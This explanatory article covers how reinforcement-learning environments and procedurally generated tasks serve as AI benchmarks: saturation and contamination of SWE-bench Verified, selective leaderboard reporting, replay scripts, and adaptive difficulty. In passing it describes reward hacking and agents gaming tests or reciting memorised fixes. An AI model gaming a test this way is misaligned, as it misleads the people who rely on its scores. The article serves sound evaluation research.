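# Reinforcement-learning environments as evolving tests of what AI agents can do

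## What a reinforcement-learning environment is, and why fixed tests wear out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in a setting, called its environment, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. For a long time most environments were board games, video games and simulated robots. Developers now also build them from code repositories, copies of websites and office software, because many agents are large language models that can type commands and click buttons. Developers can use the same environments to test agents as well as train them, and some research groups and companies argue that these tests will stay useful for longer than fixed lists of questions.

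### One software repair, step by step

The login code in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python, once queried the user database even when it had received no username. Django's contributors fixed this small fault years ago, and repairing it is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the test works.

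An agent attempting the task first observes the text of the bug report and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It then takes an action, such as running a command that lists the files, and the output is its next observation. It opens the file with the login code and adds two lines that make the function return early when the username or password is missing. Saving this edit changes the state of the environment, so every later command runs on the new version of the file. The agent may run some tests of its own, read an error message and revise. When it submits, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent has never seen. The first set checks that the bug is gone, using tests that fail on the original code. The second set contains tests that already passed before the fix and should still pass, so it catches repairs that break something else. The agent succeeds and receives a reward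 of 1 only if every test passes; otherwise, the reward is 0.

In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, possible observations, a rule for which observation the agent receives, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The Django case is partially observable because the agent sees only what its commands print, not the whole disk, and has to choose each action from the history so far. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. In the Django task every reward before the last is zero, so the agent gets no credit for a repair that is nearly right.

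A task is a starting situation in an environment, together with a goal and a way of scoring it, such as the Django bug. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit on time or steps. The grader decides how far the agent accomplished the task. For the Django bug, the grader is the unseen tests; elsewhere it may be a language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" measures the model and harness together, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

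People in the field use its terms loosely, particularly "environment" and "task". Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, note that in the older literature an environment includes the reward function and the spread of starting states, and a task is one starting state. Among the people who now build environments for AI companies, some mean a single software container with a single task, and others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A claim to have built a thousand environments may therefore mean a thousand applications or a thousand bugs to fix. Sources also disagree about where the harness belongs. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* includes it in the environment, while a speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer includes it in the agent and calls an environment "a task plus a world".

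### Saturation, contamination and gaming

A static benchmark gives every system the same test items, no matter when it is tested. This makes scores comparable, but it is also why such tests wear out.

A test is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed exp(−R²), an index that approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but it can also be high when the leading models all do equally badly. It also depends on sample size, and to stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as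 if it had only √n. For a 500-item test with best and fifth-best scores of 80% and 78%, this gives an index of 0.97, while using all 500 items would give 0.55. When they switched to the full count, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92) but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

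SWE-bench Verified shows how a test saturates. Scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year, according to Anthropic, and then slowed: in the six months to February 2026 the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a good repair fails. About 82 of the 500 tasks have faults of this kind, so a flawless programmer with no inside knowledge might have scored only about 84%, close to the existing record.

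Some models had been trained on test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. In the same February 2026 report, OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns. Given the Django login bug's task number and a fragment of the bug report, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, down to the exact condition in the added line. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from a different fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task from its identification number alone. Contamination can also help an agent pass a faulty test. One task requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. The report shows that contamination happened and helped, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

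Gaming a test means raising the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. An agent can do this, which is called reward hacking, or its developer can. The best-documented recent case of gaming by a developer comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in one month before it released Llama 4, under a policy that let selected companies publish only their best result. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the selection effect does not depend on their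 impartiality. Chatbot Arena's users write new questions every day, so it is not a static benchmark, but the new questions gave no protection against a developer selecting its best score.

### Two ways to reach the ceiling

Systems may reach the top score on a test because they have acquired the ability it is meant to measure, or because they can score well without it. An arithmetic test on which every pocket calculator gets full marks is still sound, but it can no longer rank calculators. A software-repair test on which models recall the published fix is unsound, and its earlier scores are misleading too. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by giving the same systems new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, since the ability carries over to new tasks but memorized answers do not.

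The survey by Akhtar and colleagues gives weak evidence about which cause is more common. If leaked answers were the main reason that benchmarks saturate, those with private test items should last longer than public ones. The survey found no difference, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Age and small size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the joint analysis. The effect of age looks modest in the raw figures, with 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five.

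### Atari games and the agent that does not look

Researchers learned early that an agent can still rely on memorising when it is tested in an environment. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and earns reward as the game score rises. With dozens of games in one format, it became a standard test of reinforcement learning. But the console had no source of randomness. Games started from identical or nearly identical states, and a given sequence of actions always led to the same result, so an agent could do well by learning a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen.

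In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Marlos Machado and colleagues illustrated this worry with the Brute, a program that searches for high-scoring sequences of actions and plays them back. They proposed "sticky actions", in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability at every step of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. A sequence of 20 presses, each different from the one before, then has about a 0.3% chance of running as planned, so the agent has to react to what is on the screen. Sticky actions don't change the games themselves, however, so an agent can still memorize a maze. Procgen, a set of games whose levels an algorithm generates from a random seed, was released soon afterwards to address that weakness.

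The flaw returned with language-model agents that operate computers. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. They ran it on OSWorld, which tests desktop work; MobileWorld, which tests phone use; and their own DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance and opening screen of 15 mobile apps.

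| Share of tasks completed | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The script succeeds because of how the first two tests are designed. When every episode of a task starts from the same state and nothing is random, one recorded success works every time it is replayed. The script's expected score on a task is therefore the chance that the model succeeds at least once in k recorded attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if the model's success rate is p. If a model completes a task 30% of the time, five attempts will produce a working recording 83% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can score on these tests without seeing the screen. It does not show that the leading model's own 70.6% came from memory, and that model's 45.7% on DigiWorld, where memory helps little, suggests a good deal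 of real skill.

### Four claims for environments

Advocates often combine several claims into one when they argue for environments. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) states that evaluation environments "must evolve faster than the models they test". Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that static benchmarks quickly go out of date and that human evaluation cannot keep pace. *From RLHF to RL Environments*, by Invisible, a company that sells environments, names "evolving evaluations" as a core ingredient of further progress. These statements involve at least four separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

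Memorised answers are useless if an algorithm can produce a new level, file layout or set of customer records for each episode. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) takes this furthest, with a benchmark that can generate both new games and new opponents on demand. The collapse of the replay script on DigiWorld is good evidence that new instances defeat memorising, but it is not much evidence of how long a test lasts. Among the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues surveyed, the 14 that generate items from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the 46 that do not. A system may learn the template, which is an ability, but possibly a narrow one.

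Another is that a test that adapts has no maximum score for models to reach. Li and colleagues observe that a fixed dataset is too hard for a weak learner and too easy for a strong one, whereas an environment can adjust its difficulty. Competitive games become harder without a designer's help, because the opponents improve. *TextArena* (2025), a collection of more than 57 text games, is based on the argument that a relative score has no clear upper limit. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues pit language models against each other at chess, poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, and write that rising strength of play prevents saturation. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same expected payoff, so once all the models play close to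 equilibrium, none can beat another and the ranking no longer separates them. Relative scores also don't show how well the models play in absolute terms. The chess ratings in Game Arena put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 122, but these figures only measure distance from the lowest-rated model, which is set at zero. If every model improved equally, no rating would change. To measure absolute strength, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had to match the models against the chess engine Stockfish.

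The third claim, that renewal defeats leakage, is about tasks written after a model's training has ended. Their content is new, unlike that of fresh instances drawn from an old generator. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic refreshes and rotating hidden subsets for this reason. But newly written tasks can still resemble the old ones closely enough that a model can be trained for them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test drawn from the same kind of question.

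The last claim is that interactive tests measure abilities that fixed questions do not. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) call a test interactive only when what the system meets next depends on what it did before and that dependence matters to the judgement, so a scripted conversation with many turns does not qualify. Interactive tests can show whether an agent notices a mistake, recovers from it or asks for what it lacks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive tasks released in 2026, is one example. Xuan and colleagues do not want every benchmark to become interactive, and they warn that an agent can learn the quirks of a simulator much as a model can memorise answers.

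In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the ability to seek information. They gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short and seemingly paradoxical story with a hidden explanation. A model had 20 turns in which to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an answer. Without questions, every model scored zero. With them, scores ranged from 4.3% for Qwen3-max to 30.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The zeros partly reflect selection, since the researchers kept only puzzles that require questions. A second experiment, in which models rebuilt a web page from a vague description, was less successful at isolating this ability. Twenty rounds of questions raised Grok 4.1 Fast from 53.2 to 57.1 points and Kimi K2 from 48.9 to 49.0, but GPT-5 mini scored higher than both, with or without questions. The 46 puzzles are also a fixed set, so a model that had seen the explanations in its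 training data could answer correctly without asking anything.

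## Generating endless levels from a random seed

Procedural generation uses an algorithm to make levels or tasks, usually from a random seed. Video-game developers like such algorithms because they are fairly quick to write and easy to debug. People who test AI agents use them because every episode can take place in a level the agent has never seen.

### From seed to episode

A seed is a whole number, such as 48,213. A program feeds it into a pseudorandom number generator, a routine that produces a long sequence of numbers that look random but are always the same for a given seed. The level generator takes the next number whenever it makes a choice, such as where to put a wall. The same seed therefore always gives the same level, so two laboratories can test their agents on identical levels by sharing a list of seeds.

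*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes a level generator for a simple version of Zelda, in which the player must pick up a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies. The generator draws a maze and removes some walls at random. It puts the player on a random empty tile, places the key and the door at random spots far away, and then adds the enemies. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the difficulty. Justesen and colleagues built generators for four games and estimate that each can produce around 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

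A random process can easily produce a level that nobody can finish, for instance by walling off the door. If 1% of the levels in a test are impossible, a perfect agent scores only 99%. The Zelda generator avoids impossible levels because its maze starts out fully connected and removing walls cannot close a path. Other generators check each result afterwards. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on 44 kinds of algorithmic problem, runs a solver on new puzzles, discards any that have no solution, and accepts every correct solution when there are several. Once a level has passed its check, the episode begins, and the next episode starts from a new seed.

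Srivastava and colleagues also calculate how likely it is that a model has already seen a problem. They argue that each kind of problem has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances and a training corpus holds fewer than 10¹², so the chance of an exact match is below one in a thousand. However, they elsewhere give a minimum of only 10¹² instances for two of their tasks, placing queens on a chessboard and satisfying logical formulas, and at that size the same calculation no longer shows that a match is unlikely. A large count can also consist mostly of relabelled versions of the same problems. BeyondBench varies its Sudoku puzzles partly by permuting the digits, which turns one grid into 9! = 362,880 grids that can all be solved by the same deductions.

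### A family of environments

Researchers usually describe a generator as a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context, c, to the decision process that models a single environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version described here, and *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research problems, still uses the same framework. The context stays fixed during an episode and can affect the starting state, how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what earns reward. It may be the seed of a level in a video game, the friction of the floor in a robot simulator or the patient in a medical setting.

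The tester chooses one set of contexts for training, C_train, and another for testing, C_test. Let J(π, C) be the average total reward that an agent with policy π, its rule for choosing actions, earns over the contexts in C. The generalisation gap is then

G(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

If finishing a level earns 10 points, an agent that finishes 95% of its training levels and 40% of unseen ones averages 9.5 points in training and 4.0 in testing, a gap of 5.5. An agent that presses buttons at random and finishes 2% of both has a gap of zero, which is why Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap only as a supplement. The gap is also zero whenever the training and test levels are identical, as they were in the original Atari tests, however much the agent has memorised.

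### Procgen

OpenAI's researchers began with a single game, CoinRun, which they introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues expanded this into Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games. The generators vary the layout, the graphics, and when and where objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues do not guarantee that every level is solvable, but they believe that more than 99% are.

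One experiment tested how many levels an agent needs to do well on new ones. Agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, then played levels outside those sets. With small training sets, they almost always did much better on the levels they knew, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between familiar and new levels. This is less surprising given how often agents repeat each level. An agent with 500 training levels has an average of 400,000 steps for each, and since a CoinRun episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, it plays each level at least 400 times on average. With 100,000 levels, that minimum falls to two.

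In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, the agents' scores on the training levels also rose as the set grew. In supervised learning, by contrast, more examples usually make the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains many easy levels, which prepare the agent for the harder ones.

Cobbe and colleagues then removed the randomness. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, starting each episode at the first level, moving on after each success and stopping at the first failure. This roughly imitates training on Atari games. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got beyond the twentieth. Their training curves showed steady progress, but when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the same agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

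Scores on unseen levels can improve considerably. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which teams submitted training code and the organisers ran it on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps. The 16 public games and four secret ones each contributed equally to the result. On a scale from roughly 0 to 1, the winner scored 0.608 on random levels, against 0.200 for the organisers' baseline. The same team won a parallel contest without the limit on training levels, scoring 0.768. The secret games tested whether a training method worked on a game its designers had not seen, but every agent still trained on the game in which it was tested. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises later work, which found that simple network changes and greater scale often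 improve results on Procgen further.

### What a bare seed leaves out of the tester's control

Kirk and colleagues accept that generating levels produces variety, but they argue that a test built on seeds alone is imprecise. The tester can't tell from a seed such as 48,213 whether a level is dark, slippery or full of enemies, so they can choose only how many seeds to use for training. This leaves three possible protocols.

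An agent can train on a single level and then be tested on all the others. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that does this, probably because it is so hard. The agent can also train on a small set, such as Procgen's 200 or 500 levels, and be tested on the full range. Finally, it can train on every level except a few held back for testing. This last protocol shows little more than that the agent has not memorised individual levels, but Kirk and colleagues think it should be the standard throughout reinforcement learning, since the usual practice had been to test agents on the same levels they trained on.

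None of these protocols shows what kind of novelty an agent can handle. To test that, the tester needs to set particular properties of the environment. Kirk and colleagues describe a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies within the range the agent trained on. With both at 0.5, each value is familiar but the combination is new, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Friction of 1.1 and gravity of 1.5 lie outside both training ranges, so that test is extrapolation. An agent might pass the first two tests and fail the third, but an average over random seeds would hide the difference.

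Their remedy is to combine generation with factors the researcher controls. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, an algorithm lays out the floors while the researcher sets the visual style. MiniHack lets a designer specify as much of a dungeon as an experiment requires and generates the rest. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 use seed-based generation, and many of these already have some controllable factors.

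CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so "collect the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that when the coin was moved to random places, agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training on more seeds does not help, because the coin is at the right-hand end in every ordinary level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent. An agent may collect the coin only because it lies on the way to the wall, so collecting it does not show that the agent learned the goal.

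Varying the right factor during training does help agents generalize. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then handle coins in any position. This is unusually good extrapolation from so little variation, but the researchers had to know to vary the coin's position, and they knew because an earlier test had exposed the problem.

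Justesen and colleagues had already found the same problem with whole levels. On Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, their best training method produced agents that won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five levels made by human designers. One of those five has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces, but it is unclear why the agents also failed the other four. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, agents did about as well on human-made levels as on generated ones. A generator can therefore match human design well enough for skills to carry over, but scores on generated levels alone are not enough to tell whether it has.

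### Reasoning Gym

The same method works for language models, with written problems in place of game levels. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 generators for algebra, graph theory, logic, puzzles and other subjects, each with a program that checks the answers. Each task is a single question, so an episode consists of one answer. The generators offer the kind of control that Kirk and colleagues wanted. A difficulty setting might fix the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word, while stylistic settings change variable names or phrasing without making the problem harder.

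On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 63.5% of problems correctly and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, compared with 41.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, which had no special training in reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the comparison between easy and hard settings is still useful.

| Fall in accuracy from easy to hard settings | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9% | 61.8% |
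| Graphs | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| Geometry | 33.1% | 11.8% |
| Algorithms | 25.6% | 27.9% |

Stojanovski and colleagues infer that the models' competence is shallow and that the models may be applying solution templates. The drops in score also fit a simpler explanation, that errors accumulate over longer calculations. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete ten steps without error 82% of the time but fifty steps only 36% of the time. Its method may be general but carried out unreliably. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to estimate the error rate per step on easy problems and check whether it predicts the score on hard ones.

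Stojanovski and colleagues also used the generators to test whether skills carry over from one kind of problem to another, by training small models with reinforcement learning on some tasks and testing them on others. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic problems raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra, however, lowered its score on a set of visual puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. Some of the improvement may come from learning to format answers so that the checking program can read them, since the reward for correct formatting rose sharply at the start of training.

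Two established mathematics benchmarks provide a stronger test because the generators did not produce their questions. After training on generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, a gain of about ten times the standard error of the difference. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points on MATH. On the easier GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 points, which is well within the noise. Training on generated problems can therefore improve performance on other problems, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model and the benchmark.

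### New versions of old questions

A generator protects a test against memorising only if testers keep drawing new instances from it. Many testers use a fixed set instead, because it makes comparisons easier. *ArgGYM* (2026), which tests reasoning about arguments that can defeat one another, has a generator but scores all its models on the same 1,440 instances. *Agentick* (2026) provides 37 generated grid-world tasks and evaluates every agent on 25 fixed seeds per task and difficulty level. The code and seeds are public, so anyone can reproduce the 3,700 test episodes in advance. Both tests are static benchmarks until someone generates new instances, which takes only moments.

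Several studies from 2026 compare models' scores on familiar questions with their scores on altered versions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for software repair. It takes 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and randomly rewrites the code without changing what it does, by swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming local variables or adding code that never runs. A repair still has to pass the original tests.

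Four models, two harnesses and two benchmarks gave 16 configurations. The success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in six configurations. Agents also took up to 9.9% more steps, and their token costs rose by up to 23.0%. Because the rewrites are random, someone searching for the worst rewrite could do at least this much damage. Contamination could also be greater than these figures indicate, because the bug report stays the same. A model that remembers the published fix, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django login bug, can still use it in the rewritten repository.

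Researchers have often altered GSM8K, a fixed set of primary-school math word problems. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in its questions and appeared to show that models had learned the originals too closely. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated that experiment and found a significant effect in only 40% of the models. One model, gemma-7b-it, fell from 31.0% on the originals to 22.8% on the variants. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance is 0.043 for that model alone, but 0.588 after correcting for the number of models tested. Some scores also differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, probably because the models' files had changed since the original study. These differences are larger than the effect being studied.

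*GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of the problems as well as their surface details. Without filtering, accuracy on the new problems fell by 1.35% for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.09% for Grok 3, and the drop was significant for 11 of 14 models. Under the strictest filter, accuracy fell by 12.40% and 13.96% for the same two models, and the drop was significant for all 14. A filter may leave problems that are harder as well as newer, so the larger drops are weaker evidence of memorisation.

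The largest drops come from studies whose altered tasks differ from the originals in more than novelty. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked models to construct finite automata, simple abstract machines that accept some strings of symbols and reject others. The models scored 84–90% on familiar problems and 20.67–59.12% on unseen ones. But researchers wrote a third of the unseen problems by hand and derived the rest from a theorem, and any extra difficulty this introduced would widen the gap. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) keeps the numbers in competition problems but scrambles the text, for example by running it vertically. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% of its accuracy on average and Qwen3-30B lost 47%, which probably reflects trouble with reading more than with mathematics. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new customer-service tasks, and models that had nearly saturated an older benchmark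 did worse on them, but the method was designed to make tasks difficult.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a way to make such comparisons more trustworthy. Before scoring a model, the tester decides on a set of changes that should not affect the ability being tested, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant sentence. The tester then reports scores on the original and altered items, each with a margin of error. A difference larger than chance is evidence, though not proof, that the model depends on familiar patterns. Few developers follow such a procedure. In an audit of 41 documents reporting test results, Angulo and colleagues found that under a quarter of the documents in each group addressed regeneration.

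### Billions of seeds, ten mechanics

Suppose a test contains ten game mechanics, such as keys that open doors, ice on which the player slides and crates that hold down switches. Each level uses one of them, with equal probability, and a 32-bit seed determines the rest, which allows about 4.3 billion levels. An agent that has memorised a million levels will recognise a new one about 0.02% of the time, so memorising barely helps. However, an agent needs only about 29 random levels on average to meet all ten mechanics, since 10 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + ¹⁄₁₀) ≈ 29. If it masters seven mechanics and always fails at the other three, it will score about 70%, however many seeds the tester uses.

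Testing on more levels makes that 70% figure more precise but doesn't make it apply more widely. With 1,000 test levels, its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the tester instead wants to estimate what share of all such mechanics the agent could master, and treats these ten as a random sample, the evidence is seven successes out of ten. The standard error is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 points. More levels would not reduce this error. To halve it, someone would have to design thirty more mechanics.

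*TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents in generated environments, requires different seeds to produce meaningfully different scenarios, "not just parameter swaps". Training experiments also provide direct evidence that variety among generators matters. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on 20,000 programming problems of four types led to better results on mathematics problems outside the training domain than training on 20,000 of one type. *RLVE* (2025) likewise found that adding training environments improves performance in environments the model has never trained in.

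An agent can master a generator's levels without getting much better at other tasks. *Agentick* scores agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a reference program written for each task. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 250,000 examples of the reference programs' moves raised its score from 0.228 to 0.447, well above the 0.309 of GPT-5 mini, which had no such training. But GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.437, in the category of tasks that require an agent to infer a rule from a few examples or adapt when the rules change. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trained a small model separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks and compared its score on each task with its performance on other benchmarks. Training transferred best from tasks on which the model ended with a middling score, while tasks on which it reached a near-perfect score transferred no better than the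 rest. One possible reason is that some tasks have so few kinds of answer that a model can master them without learning anything broadly useful.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of mastery is a fault in a test. Angulo and colleagues classify it as contamination when the item is new but its template is so familiar that the model can bypass the intended reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which BeyondBench is meant to measure. The disagreement is largely about what a score should establish. A model that solves every new Sudoku has shown that it can solve Sudoku, whatever it practised on. A developer who cites the same score as evidence of general logical reasoning also needs to show that the model can solve other kinds of puzzles.

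Reasoning Gym can be used to test both claims. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) divides its test problems into fresh instances of the training tasks, harder versions of those tasks, and types of task absent from training. The last group comes from four held-out generators, including one for counting the primes in a range and one for counting how often a letter occurs in a text. A model that does well only on the fresh instances has mastered the generator at the settings it trained on. Success on the held-out generators would be evidence of a broader ability, although four generators are a small sample of the problems a model might meet.

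## Difficulty that rises with the agent

A generator can make endless new levels, but an agent may still learn to pass all of them if the maximum difficulty never changes. Testers can keep a test challenging by raising the difficulty whenever the agent succeeds, by having a designer search for tasks the agent still fails, or by making agents compete. Each method also changes what a score means, because two agents may have faced different tasks or opponents.

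### A setting that goes up after success

The November 2025 paper *RLVE* describes training language models in 400 environments whose difficulty adapts to the model. As in Reasoning Gym, each environment has a program that generates problems, such as Sudoku puzzles or lists to sort, and a program that checks the answers. Each environment's difficulty level is a whole number with no upper limit. The researchers designed the levels so that a model that can solve harder problems can also solve easier ones. In the sorting environment, for example, higher levels have longer lists, and a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten.

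Training begins at difficulty level 0. The program counts the model's correct attempts at the current top level and, after a minimum number of attempts, calculates its accuracy. If accuracy is at least 90%, the program raises the top level by one. The count then resets. New problems come from a range of levels ending at the top one, and this range moves up as the model improves, so the model stops practising levels it has mastered. Each environment keeps its own range.

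To test what happens without adaptation, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting, and separately on multiplication, with difficulty levels fixed at 0–1, 0–20 or 0–100. They tracked the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, because problems that it always or never solves contribute nothing to training. With levels 0–1, this share eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, because the model had mastered all the problems. When the range was too wide for the model to master, the share stayed above zero but well below that of the adaptive version, because few problems were at a useful difficulty. No single range would suit every environment. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level that models had reached varied from 0 to 12.

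The researchers tested four models on 50 problems from each of 50 environments kept out of training. All four did better as the number of training environments rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. Training on all 400 environments also raised a small model's average score on six established benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with its original training data raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing. This comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptive difficulty, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the original data. A more direct test used the same 256 environments but fixed the difficulty range at 0–20, which includes every level that adaptive training had reached. The models did consistently worse than with adaptive difficulty.

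A tester could use a similar procedure and report the highest level that a model passes. Suppose a problem at level n takes n steps, and one model gets each step right 99% of the time while another does so 99.9% of the time. On a fixed set of ten-step problems they score 90% and 99%, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. But the longest problems that each model solves 90% of the time have about 10 steps and 105 steps, which shows that the second model is much more reliable over long tasks.

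To serve as a test, the training procedure would need one change, which is to fix the number of attempts in advance. Its top level never goes down, so with repeated checks a model would sooner or later pass a level it has not mastered. If the procedure checked accuracy after every ten attempts, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a 38% chance of getting at least nine right in a single check, and about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in five checks.

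### A designer that searches for weaknesses

The difficulty of a sorting problem depends mainly on the length of the list, but the difficulty of a maze depends on where every wall stands. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm called the designer searches for levels that suit the agent's current ability. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, develops several versions based on regret. The regret of an agent π on a level θ is

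Regret(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ),

where V(π, θ) is the average total reward the agent earns on that level and V*(θ) is the highest average that any agent could earn there.

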